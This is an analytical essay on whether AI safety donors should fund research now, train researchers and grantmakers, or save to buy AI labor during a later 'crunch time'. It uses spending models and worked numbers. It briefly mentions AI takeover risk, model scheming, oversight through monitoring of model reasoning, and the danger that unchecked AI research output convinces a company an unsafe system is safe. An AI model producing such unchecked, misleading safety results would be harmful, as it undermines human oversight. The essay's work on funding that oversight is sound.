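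The two views are compatible because existing kinds of organization can't use most of the money. He estimates that funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence would take only about 7% of what donors will have, so donors can fund them much more generously and still have a large sum left for AI labor. Most of that sum belongs to people who can't sell their shares yet. A funder who expects to receive some of it, or whose goals are similar to those of the future recipients, can treat present and future money as a single budget. She should then spend what is available today and let the new donors fund the later years.

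He has compared what $1 million would achieve at different times. He thinks giving it to nonprofits today would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 1.5 in a million. He estimates that investing it and then spending it on computing power during the explosion would lower the chance by about 0.4 in a million with average investment growth, or perhaps 1 in a million if the donor invested better than others. He also considers saving it until afterwards to buy control of distant galaxies, which would require that property rights survive and that someone is willing to sell. He thinks this is unlikely to be possible, but values it, in expectation, as much as a 0.5 in a million reduction in the chance of a takeover. He doesn't show how he reached these numbers, and warns that they could easily change.

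They do allow a rough calculation. If doubling the spending on nonprofits halves the value of an extra dollar, the field could spend between one and a half and four times as much as it does now before computing power became the better buy. Over three years, that would be roughly $7–18 billion of the roughly $100 billion he expects donors to have. The right share for donors as a group to spend would then be more than MacAskill's 5% but less than Manifund's 30–50%. Donors who already have cash should spend a much larger share than the group's average, because most of the others can't spend yet.

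But Stein-Perlman makes an exception for donors who don't know what to fund. He thinks few donations are even a fifth as good as the best ones, and almost all of his friends wish they had saved the money they gave until they were better informed. A donor who spent a year looking and found something five times as good would gain far more than she was likely to lose by waiting. This reason for waiting has nothing to do with AI labor, and it no longer applies once she has found something good to fund.

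## The case for training people and building organizations first

A donor who is saving because she doesn't know what to fund could instead pay to train people who would know. Supporters of capacity building think alignment research as a whole also needs such people. They expect AI labor to be worth most to people who can choose good problems, divide up the work and recognize a wrong answer, and they doubt that anyone can train them in a few months. A donor who saves everything might later be able to buy all the AI labor she wants but find nobody to direct it.

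This argument works only if trained people make AI labor more productive, rather than just adding their own work to it. Training them must also take longer than donors will have once crunch time starts.

### Adding to AI labor or multiplying it

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two models of how human and AI research combine. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people become research managers, and the AI systems work for them like graduate students. How much the systems achieve depends on how well people can direct them and judge their results.

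Suppose AI systems will do 4,000 researcher-years of alignment research during crunch time. In the additive picture, the 40 researcher-years that our funder can pay for today would add 1% to that total. In the multiplicative picture, she could use her $10 million to train the people who will direct the AI systems. If the training made them 10% better at directing, output would rise by the equivalent of 400 researcher-years, or by 4,000 if AI labor were ten times as plentiful. Gietelink Oldenziel writes that research experience gained now would be worth ten times as much at crunch time. He doesn't derive this number, and he calls both pictures highly simplified.

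Training comes first because it takes longer than buying AI labor. A funder can buy AI labor within hours if someone will sell it to her, but she can't hire experienced researchers who don't exist yet. The multiplicative picture alone isn't a reason to favor training over saving, since doubling the AI labor would also double the output.

One reader of the post said expertise helped them use language models. They got useful answers only when they asked about things they almost knew already, because a model usually gave several convincing wrong answers before the right one. This is one person's experience with the models of 2025, and the reader wasn't sure whether the problem would grow or shrink as models improved.

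Another reader doubted that human expertise would be the main limit for long. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem could study it now to supervise them later. Or she could work on scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or having models debate each other. The reader expected oversight to help more, because developers won't be able to use their best systems if they can't do so safely. Better oversight would also help with everyone's research problems, not just one.

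The reply was that nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can show that oversight has made a stronger model as safe as a weaker one. Showing this would take the kind of basic research the critic had put second. The critic answered that a safety team only has to judge whether two plans are equally worrying. Even if the critic is right, people have to develop the oversight methods and learn to use them, so the objection affects what a funder should train people to do more than whether to train them.

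### How long it takes to train a researcher

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives a funder's view of training. Bergal works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She starts from the idea that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work in the field for life has almost doubled their own impact.

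This works only if people's career choices are easy to influence. Bergal's main evidence that they are comes from a 2023 survey, in which her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Of these, 60% put a program or organization her team funded among their top four influences, and 25% named a university group. Bergal warns that the results may be skewed, because the team found some respondents through such organizations and the respondents knew who was asking. The answers also mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022.

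She counts the research a recruit would do over a whole career, which is too long a period for a donor who expects crunch time in two years. A recruit who needs a year to become useful would contribute one year of ordinary research before then, instead of forty. The case for hiring that recruit depends mostly on what they could add during crunch time.

Some people become useful quickly. Bergal writes that Max Nadeau, then a student, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning course before helping to teach it at Redwood, a research organization. That led to an internship there, and he now makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. Founders tend to take longer. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about the dangers of AI in his first week at university in 2015, but he didn't start Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, until 2023.

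Before founding Apollo, Hobbhahn went through MATS, one of the field's main training programs. MATS fellows do research under a mentor for 12 weeks and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. The program that began on 28 September 2026 lasts about ten weeks. MATS reports that more than 500 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

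MATS doesn't say how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway. It has admitted only 4–7% of applicants, so many of them probably would have. Some people also worry that programs like this supply staff to companies that are making AI more powerful. Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting the field's ideas or giving influence to the wrong people, but she thinks the good has substantially outweighed the harm.

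MATS offers each fellow about $43,000 in stipend and computing budget for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. Suppose the full cost per fellow, including staff and mentors, is $100,000. Our funder's $10 million would train 100 fellows, of whom 75 might stay in the field. If a third of those wouldn't have entered it otherwise, she would have added 25 researchers, who could do 50 researcher-years of work in two years. That is slightly more than the 40 researcher-years she could buy directly, but someone would also have to pay $12.5 million in salaries. Training therefore looks worse than hiring if there are good people to hire, but better if there aren't or if the new researchers will direct large amounts of AI labor.

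The number of people in the field has grown steadily but not very fast. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical work, and their number had been growing by 21% a year. At that rate, there would be just under 1,000 by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. A commenter estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year.

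McAleese based these estimates on organizations' websites, their staff's LinkedIn pages and their publications. He assumed that each organization had always had as many staff as it has now, which makes the early numbers too high and the growth rate too low. But he also included more organizations in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from better counting. Another commenter noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upward and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field.

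### Organizations, trust and tools

MATS also shows how long it can take to build an organization. In 2019, Coefficient Giving first granted $250,000 to the student project that became MATS. The first group had five fellows, and the project had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes about 100 fellows at a time and began running three programs a year in 2026, seven years after that grant. More money might have sped this up, but a training program also needs mentors, and a senior researcher can supervise only a few junior researchers well.

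Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organizations need time to hire, expand and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It also expects many new donors and wants the field to be able to use their money well.

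Manifund's point about crowding is also a reason to train people and build organizations first, because the more money other donors have, the more valuable it is to have people and organizations that can spend it well. A commenter on Bergal's essay made the same argument about donors with shares in Anthropic and added that capacity building should start as soon as possible because it takes time to produce results.

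Coefficient Giving can also move quickly. Only 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment research organization called Resolution. But the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was already a well-known alignment researcher. Funders can decide quickly partly because applicants like these have spent many years earning their reputations.

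The tools for automated research may also take a long time to build. An advocate of doing such research outside AI companies has argued that the main obstacle is setting up the infrastructure, including the software that assigns tasks to models, runs their experiments and tracks the results. This could take more than two years. The advocate wanted to start with existing models so that an outside group could get more out of each new model as soon as it came out.

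The two-year figure is a guess, and better models will make some of the software unnecessary. Still, David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, also recommends building research infrastructure now. He reports that Anthropic, which tries to have AI do as much of its staff's work as possible, traced its remaining difficulties to models that lacked context and tools. An organization can fix much of this by writing down how it works and connecting models to its data, and it wouldn't have to redo this work for each new model.

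### The shortage of grantmakers

Someone also has to decide where the money goes. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it, but it seems roughly right. Bergal's team had 11 staff and made up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 people there alone, though some may not investigate grants.

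People who write about the shortage often mention that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million in a year with three investigators. The figures come from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (November 2025) by Jake Mendel, a member of the team. Mendel wrote that the team had made $40 million in grants the year before, would make over $140 million that year, and had three grant investigators. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a training place on the team, puts the 2025 total at more than $150 million. The claim is accurate, but it understates the work involved, because colleagues often helped with the non-technical side of large grants.

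Mendel also says that his team tripled its staff in a year and made about three times as many grants, and he thinks the average dollar did about as much good as before. He was judging his own team's work, but if he is right, there had been good projects that nobody had time to find or assess. One researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing time. Mendel encouraged the researcher and a colleague to be more ambitious and gave them $1 million, and they later founded a company that works on proving software correct.

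The team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. Mendel was the only candidate still under consideration when he received his offer. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment appeal from May 2026, says a new grantmaker would probably give away more than $30 million in her first year. With one fewer hire, it says, that money will usually go unspent for another year.

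A commenter on the appeal doubted this. He named five established organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who give away millions after a month or two of investigation. The person who wrote the appeal replied that some organizations want money from other funders, that some extra spending would do good but not enough, and that nobody has time to reassess every grantee every few months. Finding founders for projects that don't exist yet also takes much longer than assessing applications.

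So the shortage depends partly on standards. Mendel concedes that his team may be wrong not to lower its hiring bar much further. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, and most grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. These changes helped it increase its giving far faster than 21% a year, although it says staff time is still its main constraint.

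The shortage could get much worse for savers. Sixty grantmakers who each gave away $50 million a year would need more than thirty years to spend the $100 billion that Stein-Perlman expects donors to have. Buying AI labor might take fewer decisions, since a saver could spend billions through a few contracts, but someone would still have to choose what the AI systems work on and decide whether the results were worth paying for again.

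### Whether AI will overtake the trainees

The most serious objection to training people is that AI systems may be able to do their jobs before they have learned them. A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who start working seriously on AI safety in the following year will never be as good at research as the best AI systems. They expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and favored already putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

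The danger is greater for some skills than for others. Africa expects AI to take over a task sooner if people can specify it precisely and check the result easily, if feedback is fast, if training data is plentiful, and if the task draws on few fields. Running clearly defined experiments and implementing published methods fit this description best, and in March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to take longer to take over exploratory work, such as adapting a known technique to a new setting.

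Africa thinks the main difficulty in alignment is turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers who worry that a model might be scheming have to define scheming exactly before they can be confident that a test measures it. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at this, with no larger change for 18 months. He suspects that choosing research directions will be the last thing AI takes over. He would therefore stop paying for people whose main skill is running experiments, and spend heavily on experienced researchers with good judgment.

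Part of this forecast already looks too cautious. Africa thought AI might be slower to automate mathematics and theory than experimental work, and noted that the best model scored 37.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. These problems have definite answers, so a high score isn't evidence that AI can decide which questions matter. But Africa knew of no good benchmark for that ability and warned that it could improve suddenly, so funders might get little notice.

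If he is broadly right, short training programs have a problem, because a ten-week fellowship can teach someone to run experiments, which is what AI is learning to do fastest. Judgment about what to study usually takes years of research to develop, and researchers have gained much of it by running experiments themselves. A funder who pays only for experienced people will also run out of them eventually, though perhaps not before crunch time.

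People who favor training reply that it often produces results quickly. When someone asked about timelines under Bergal's essay, the answer was that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work in less than a year. Most capacity building would then still be worthwhile if AI advanced very fast, and only work with much younger people, such as high school students, would become less attractive. Bergal also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, as saying that each year the field is somewhat better off because of capacity building done that year or the year before. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, and gives this as a reason to expand faster.

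Another reply was that most people in AI safety do good mainly in ways other than research, such as helping others understand the danger or building tools that help governments and companies cooperate. The commenter who raised the objection agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications. But he expected newcomers who can't contribute to research to have trouble finding mentors, and thought AI agents would soon be able to replace people who manage other agents but know little about AI safety. This is also a problem for the multiplicative picture, because a human supervisor adds something only if she notices what another AI system would miss.

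Training programs are already preparing people for more than research. In 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or help the field grow, and its fellows at Coefficient Giving help investigate grants. This moves some trainees away from the work AI is taking over first and helps with the shortage of grantmakers.

Funders can also look for people who already have good judgment and need only learn about alignment. Tsimerman's institute will try to do this with mathematicians. Bergal wants more programs for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several leading AI companies are based. Coefficient Giving's new Project Tailwind looks for people who could start ambitious safety projects, including employees of those companies. An experienced mathematician or engineer might learn enough about AI safety in months, whereas a student who starts this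 year might not have comparable judgment until well after 2028.

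## A model of the three-way choice

A simple model can show how several quantities together determine whether a funder should train that mathematician, pay for research this year or save the money. Two earlier models compared spending with saving, but neither lets AI labor replace human labor.

### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, treats all donors to AI safety as a single donor. Once a decade for two centuries, the donor chooses what fraction of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, arrives at an uncertain date, and making it safe takes an uncertain amount of research. Everyone dies unless the donor has funded enough research by the time AGI arrives. If humanity survives, the donor can spend its remaining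 capital on other good things.

The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a standard deviation for both the date of AGI and the research required. The donors maximize the expected logarithm of the capital they have left after AGI, and extinction counts as zero.

The donors should spend faster the sooner they expect AGI, but never more than 5% of their capital a year. If the median date for AGI is about 2050, which surveys of the time supported, they should spend at most about 3% a year. If the median is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

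In a comment on the model, William Kiely objected to what it maximizes. He argued that if friendly AGI secures an astronomically valuable future, the donors' leftover money hardly matters, so they should make survival as likely as possible. The donors in Dickens's model would accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in exchange for enough extra capital afterwards. Dickens replied that an earlier version had maximized the chance of survival. Its best plan also involved spending faster when AGI was near, but used a much larger share of the budget. When timelines were short and returns were low, donors would spend a little each decade and then everything left, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. He dropped this version because donors who can buy only safety research will obviously spend a lot on it. But it suits a donor who cares only about alignment, and its plan looks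 a lot like saving for crunch time.

Dickens also assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. AI labor might one day make this true, but in his model it is true from the start, and research never gets cheaper. The only benefits of waiting are therefore investment returns and the chance that AGI comes later than the donors feared.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the scarce resource were labor. Dickens tried modeling capacity building as an investment that returns 20% a year. If the field had 1% of the labor it needed and the median date was 2050, the model had everyone build capacity until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labor into research. He wasn't sure he had modeled this correctly. The result also depends on three decades of compounding, since at 20% a year labor grows 237-fold in thirty years but only 1.4-fold in two.

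Dickens's 2026 model is simpler. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, he gives 15% of his starting wealth each year for the first five years and 5% a year after that. If the median time to the singularity is seven years, he gives about 20% in the first year. A commenter thought that leaving out investment returns was a serious flaw, given how much AI shares have earned. Dickens answered that an ordinary return of 5% would barely change the result, and that he didn't know how to include a very large one.

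### Cook and Corlouer's model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer model a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety and wants to make AGI as likely as possible to go well. Each year, the funder decides how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers. For each future year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. It then adds up the results, discounting them by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes.

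The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with the first preparation, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 23% more new research in a year, and doubling the influence budget produces only 15% more new influence. Influence fades with a half-life of less than three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

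Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when they were spending at most 3%. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best average rate for the years to 2030 was 25–35%, and it was highest if alignment was hard. With a median of 2040 or 2050 it was roughly 5–18%, and it was lowest if alignment was hard. A funder with little hope of reaching the steep part of the curve soon may do better to save until she can. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in the most favorable case and by less than 2% in the least favorable. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

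The results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes. He later treated nearly all of them as uncertain and searched for a schedule that did well on average. The best fixed rate he found was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates come from few samples, but they are much closer to Dickens's than the 35% is.

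AI labor could enter the model through what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend some of her remaining money. Their main results leave this period out. When they included it, they assumed that it would last half a year, that she could spend a tenth of her money, and that doubling her research budget would produce only 3.5% more research. They expected panic, secrecy and a few researchers inside the leading company doing most of the useful work. Someone who expects highly capable AI tools can assume much higher returns, but the tools then appear only as a better return on money because, as Cook later said, "Our model does not model labor".

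The economist Phil Trammell found an error in this part of the model that makes the comparison between spending before and after the alarm depend on whether the user enters money in millions or billions. The model raises yearly spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. For $1 billion a year, this gives 7.9 and 1.4 if the amount is entered as 1,000 million, but 1 and 1 if it is entered as 1 billion. Cook accepted the point and noted that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. He suggested keeping the same power throughout and multiplying the later returns by a constant. This version could easily account for falling research prices. If research became 25 times cheaper, the constant would be 25 to the power 0.3, or about 2.6. Cook has said he never computed the corrected results.

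Trammell also thought a model with a single funder suits only someone who controls the whole budget. A donor who controls part of it has to consider how others will respond, which makes this a game theory problem and much harder to solve. Cook thought the simplification worked well enough for AI safety because the donors share a goal. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, when many people with shares in AI companies plan to give. Another reader thought it would be a terrible idea to fund much weaker projects just to reach the recommended spending rate, and suspected the model wrongly assumed an unlimited supply of worthwhile projects.

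Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the choice between direct work and capacity building. The funder has a growing stock of money, skills, people and trust, and uses some of it for direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median AGI date is 2030, she should use 5–10% of the stock each year. If it is later, she should use no more than about 3%. But because the stock combines money with people, she can't use the model to decide whether to save or to train someone.

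### Adding AI labor

Our funder with $10 million can compare direct work and saving using five quantities. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Cost of a human researcher-year now | $250,000 |
| p | Later price of AI labor equal to one researcher-year | $10,000 |
| R | Factor by which her savings grow | 5 |
| a | Chance that she can buy the AI labor when she wants it | 0.5 |
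| v | Value of a later researcher-year relative to one now | left open |

The growth factor is half the low end of the range that Forethought considers plausible. One dollar buys 1/w researcher-years today. If she saves it, she will have R dollars, which will buy R/p researcher-years if anyone will sell them to her. Multiplying by the chance of that and by the value of later work, and then dividing by 1/w, shows that saving beats direct work when

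a × R × (w/p) × v > 1.

The left side is 0.5 × 5 × 25 × v, or 62.5v, so saving is better if a later researcher-year is worth more than 1.6% of one today. The funder is comparing 40 researcher-years now with an even chance of 5,000 later. If AI labor cost $25,000, v would have to exceed 4%. At the original price for AI labor but with no growth in her savings, v would have to exceed 8%. If a funder saves to hire people later, and can find them easily at today's salaries, she gains only the fivefold growth and needs v to be above 20%.

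The formula uses averages, which can mislead when the quantities are correlated. Suppose the funder's money will grow ninefold if AI advances fast and not at all if it advances slowly, and that the two cases are equally likely, so the average is still five. If AI companies will sell her their best systems only in the slow case, she will have access only when her savings haven't grown, and v has to exceed 8% instead of 1.6%. If they will sell only in the fast case, v only has to exceed 0.9%.

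### What crowding does to the result

Saving may not meet even a threshold as low as 1.6%, because AI labor will be cheap for everyone and a researcher-year may be worth much less when many others are under way. If returns are logarithmic, as in Manifund's simple model, and a thousand times as much labor is at work later, v is 0.1% and the formula gives 0.0625, so saving would be worth a sixteenth as much as direct work.

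Under this assumption, the fall in the price of research doesn't help the saver. Suppose labor has grown a thousandfold because prices have fallen 25-fold and total spending has risen 40-fold. Her money buys 25 times as many researcher-years as it would at the old price, but because everyone else's does too, each researcher-year is worth a twenty-fifth as much. It still matters that her money has grown fivefold while total spending has grown fortyfold, and that she has only an even chance of being able to buy. This is Manifund's argument about a donor's share, with AI labor included.

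Returns might diminish more slowly than this. In Cook and Corlouer's model, new research grows with spending raised to the power 0.3, and Cook's 90% range for that power runs from 0.1 to 0.6. If the same kind of curve applies to labor, the result could go either way:

| How the value of research grows with labor | v with 1,000 times more labor | Saving relative to direct work |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.1% | 0.06 |
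| Power of 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| Power of 0.6 | 6.3% | 3.9 |
| In proportion | 100% | 62.5 |

The break-even power is about 0.4, so saving is better if each doubling of labor lowers the value of an extra researcher-year by less than about a third. Anthropic's experiment used nine copies of Claude on a single problem, so it can't show what the power is for alignment research.

Timing also affects v. Ord guessed that specific research could be more than ten times as valuable if done later. A tenfold bonus would raise v to 1% in the logarithmic case, which still isn't enough, and to 8% with a power of 0.3, which is enough. But research that comes too late may be worth nothing.

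### The limit set by checking

So far the formula counts every researcher-year the funder buys, even if nobody has time to look at the results. Suppose that during a crunch time of one year, funders buy A researcher-years of AI labor, and H people can each check s of them. The usable work is then

min(A, s × H),

which means the smaller of the two. If 100 people can each check 20 researcher-years, the field can use 2,000. Our funder's $10 million would have grown to $50 million and could buy 5,000, but $30 million of that would pay for work nobody could check. If she were the only buyer, saving would still do well. She would have an even chance of 2,000 usable researcher-years, and v would have to exceed 4%.

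If other buyers already reach the limit, her savings add nothing. She could instead raise the limit by spending the $10 million now to train 20 more checkers at $500,000 each. They could check another 400 researcher-years of work, whereas direct work now gives 40 researcher-years. Training checkers is worth more than direct work if v is above 10%.

Her $10 million doesn't cover the 400 researcher-years of AI labor, which cost $4 million, or the checkers' salaries, which would cost $5 million for the year at today's rates. If other funders have already bought more AI labor than people can check, the extra checkers can use the surplus, but they still need salaries. A funder who had to cover all of this herself could train 16 people for $8 million and invest the other $2 million. After growing fivefold, that $2 million would cover $4 million in salaries and $3.2 million of AI labor, so she would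 get 320 usable researcher-years if that labor were available to buy.

A shortage of checkers also makes each usable researcher-year more valuable, because it limits how much useful work everyone else can do. Technical researchers now provide about 600 researcher-years. If usable labor can rise only to 2,000, v is about 30% even with logarithmic returns, and the 400 extra researcher-years are worth 120 of today's.

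The funder may not know whether checking will be the limit. Suppose first that v is 100% whatever happens. If checking isn't the limit, saving gives her an expected 2,500 researcher-years and training adds almost nothing. If it is, saving gives her nothing and training gives her 400. She should then save unless she is at least 86% sure that checking will be the limit. With logarithmic returns, saving is worse than direct work whether or not checking is the limit. If it isn't and a thousand times more labor is at work, the 2,500 are worth only 2.5 of today's researcher-years. Direct work is always worth 40, and training is worth 120 if checking is the limit. She should therefore choose training if she thinks the limit is more than a third likely, and direct work otherwise.

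These results depend heavily on s. If s is 50, the original 100 people could check all 5,000 researcher-years that her savings would buy. If s is 2, her 20 new checkers would add only 40 researcher-years, which is no more than direct work gives now.

The formula also assumes that the need for checking grows in proportion to the work. Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives two reasons to expect this. People have to inspect at least some fraction of any output they don't fully trust, and errors build up over long tasks. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole task will be right only 37% of the time, so someone has to check the work at regular intervals. In Liang's model, better AI systems reduce the human effort needed per unit of work, but twice as much work still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from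 his assumptions. The assumption of proportional checking fails where a machine can check the answer, as with a formal proof, and it might also fail for systems that learn during a task.

The formula assumes that unchecked work is merely useless, which may be too optimistic for alignment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI labor will get cheaper while checking gets more expensive, because experts become scarce and longer tasks take longer to give feedback. Companies will then be under pressure to use unchecked results, and hidden risks will build up. A funder who buys AI labor beyond the limit could do harm if her unchecked results persuade a company that an unsafe system is safe.

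### When AI can do only part of the research

Both formulas treat a large amount of AI labor as equal to the same amount of human labor. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli criticizes this way of counting because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

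Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. AI systems can do a share m of them, and only people can do the rest. With H people and A researcher-years of AI labor, output is

[m^(1/σ) × A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−m)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. The elasticity σ measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. At zero, every task has to grow in the same proportion. Tadepalli uses 0.61. Cook and Corlouer use a function of the same family to combine research with influence, rather than people with AI.

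Output can't exceed H × (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much AI labor the funder buys. Here H is the number of human researchers, m is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For 100 people, this limit is about 590 researcher-years if AI can do half the tasks, and about 37,000 if it can do nine-tenths. If σ were zero, the second limit would be only 1,000.

The funder can use the function to see whether more people or more AI labor would help most. Starting with 100 people and 5,000 researcher-years of AI labor, it gives these results:

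| Share of tasks AI can do | Output in researcher-years | Gain from doubling AI labor | Gain from doubling the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 520 | 4% | 87% |
| Nine-tenths | 4,200 | 63% | 16% |

When AI can do half the tasks, the field needs people far more than AI labor, so training people looks good. When AI can do nine-tenths, buying AI labor adds much more. A funder therefore has to predict both how much of the research AI will be able to do when she spends the money and what AI labor will cost. Tadepalli's elasticity is for AI research in general, and alignment research might be less flexible. He also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which could limit output even if AI could do every task.

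### Steps that have to follow one another

The models above count amounts of work, but some work also has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If AI makes a fraction f of the time k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1−f) + f/k)

times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies this to hardware design. If writing candidate designs takes 20% of a project's time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 1.25 times faster.

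AI could speed up most alignment projects by more than that. If it made 80% of a one-year project 20 times faster, the project would take 2.9 months, and it could never take less than 2.4 months because the other 20% would still take that long. The funder could use extra money to run many independent projects at once, but not to shorten any one of them further. Real projects also have steps that overlap, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it.

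Nobody knows how long those chains will be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes could hold back AI progress. It adds that an explosion could still happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that automation moves fast enough. If alignment research had longer chains than capabilities research, it would fall behind during crunch time even with plenty of money.

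This gives direct work now a value that researcher-years don't measure. Suppose a method for aligning a new kind of system needs five one-year projects, each building on the last. At the speed above, they would take more than 14 months, too long for the twelve-month crunch time that Cotra thinks possible. If a funder pays researchers to finish the first project now, the other four could be done in time, in about eleven and a half months.

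## What a saved dollar will buy

For research that can wait, the case for saving depends on how much the money grows, what AI labor costs when the donor buys it, and how much other donors are spending by then. The model used round numbers for all three, and the evidence on each supports a wide range of values.

### Growing tenfold or a hundredfold

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). For a donor who bought at that price to multiply her money tenfold, the company would have to be worth about $15 trillion. A hundredfold gain would require a value of about $150 trillion, which is more than the whole world now produces in a year.

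If investors pay twenty times a company's yearly profit, a value of $15 trillion requires a yearly profit of $750 billion, far more than any company has ever earned. But the world's workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, so Anthropic could make that profit by doing a twentieth of their work at a 25% margin. A hundredfold gain would require doing half of their work at the same margin, unless the economy had grown a great deal. Tenfold growth is therefore plausible if you expect AI to replace many workers, but hundredfold growth also requires that one company keep most of the gains or that economic output become much larger.

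Interest rates offer a rough test of MacAskill and Davidson's view that other investors don't yet expect an economic explosion. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most investors expected an explosion, lenders could charge far more than a few percent a year above inflation. As long as real rates stay at a few percent, most investors probably don't expect one.

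This is evidence about investors in general, though, and a minority of enthusiasts can bid up AI companies' shares on their own. If real interest rates did jump, investors would also pay less today for profits many years away, so share prices would rise by less than profits.

A reader of Manifund's reply thought that if such returns were easy, everyone in a position to earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. That is a good objection to anyone who claims to beat the market year after year, but MacAskill and Davidson only need to be right about one very large event before other people are. Some investors manage this, though nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

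Stein-Perlman (2026) goes further and claims that a donor who invests well can expect more than 100% a year, though he adds that his other conclusions don't depend on it. At 100% a year, money grows tenfold in a little over three years and a hundredfold in less than seven. But an expected return is an average, and a few enormous gains can dominate it. Imagine an investment that each year either quadruples or becomes worthless, with equal chances. Its expected return is 100% a year, but after three years an investor has one chance in eight of holding 64 times her money and otherwise has nothing. AI shares are less risky than this, but a donor whose expected growth is tenfold will still probably end up with less than that.

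### What could go wrong

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a 21% loss for anyone who bought at the opening. On the third day, the Nasdaq index rose about 6% because the chipmaker Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but Anthropic's shares fell. This shows that a donor can be right about the industry and still lose money on a particular company, though three days of trading are too few to predict the next three years.

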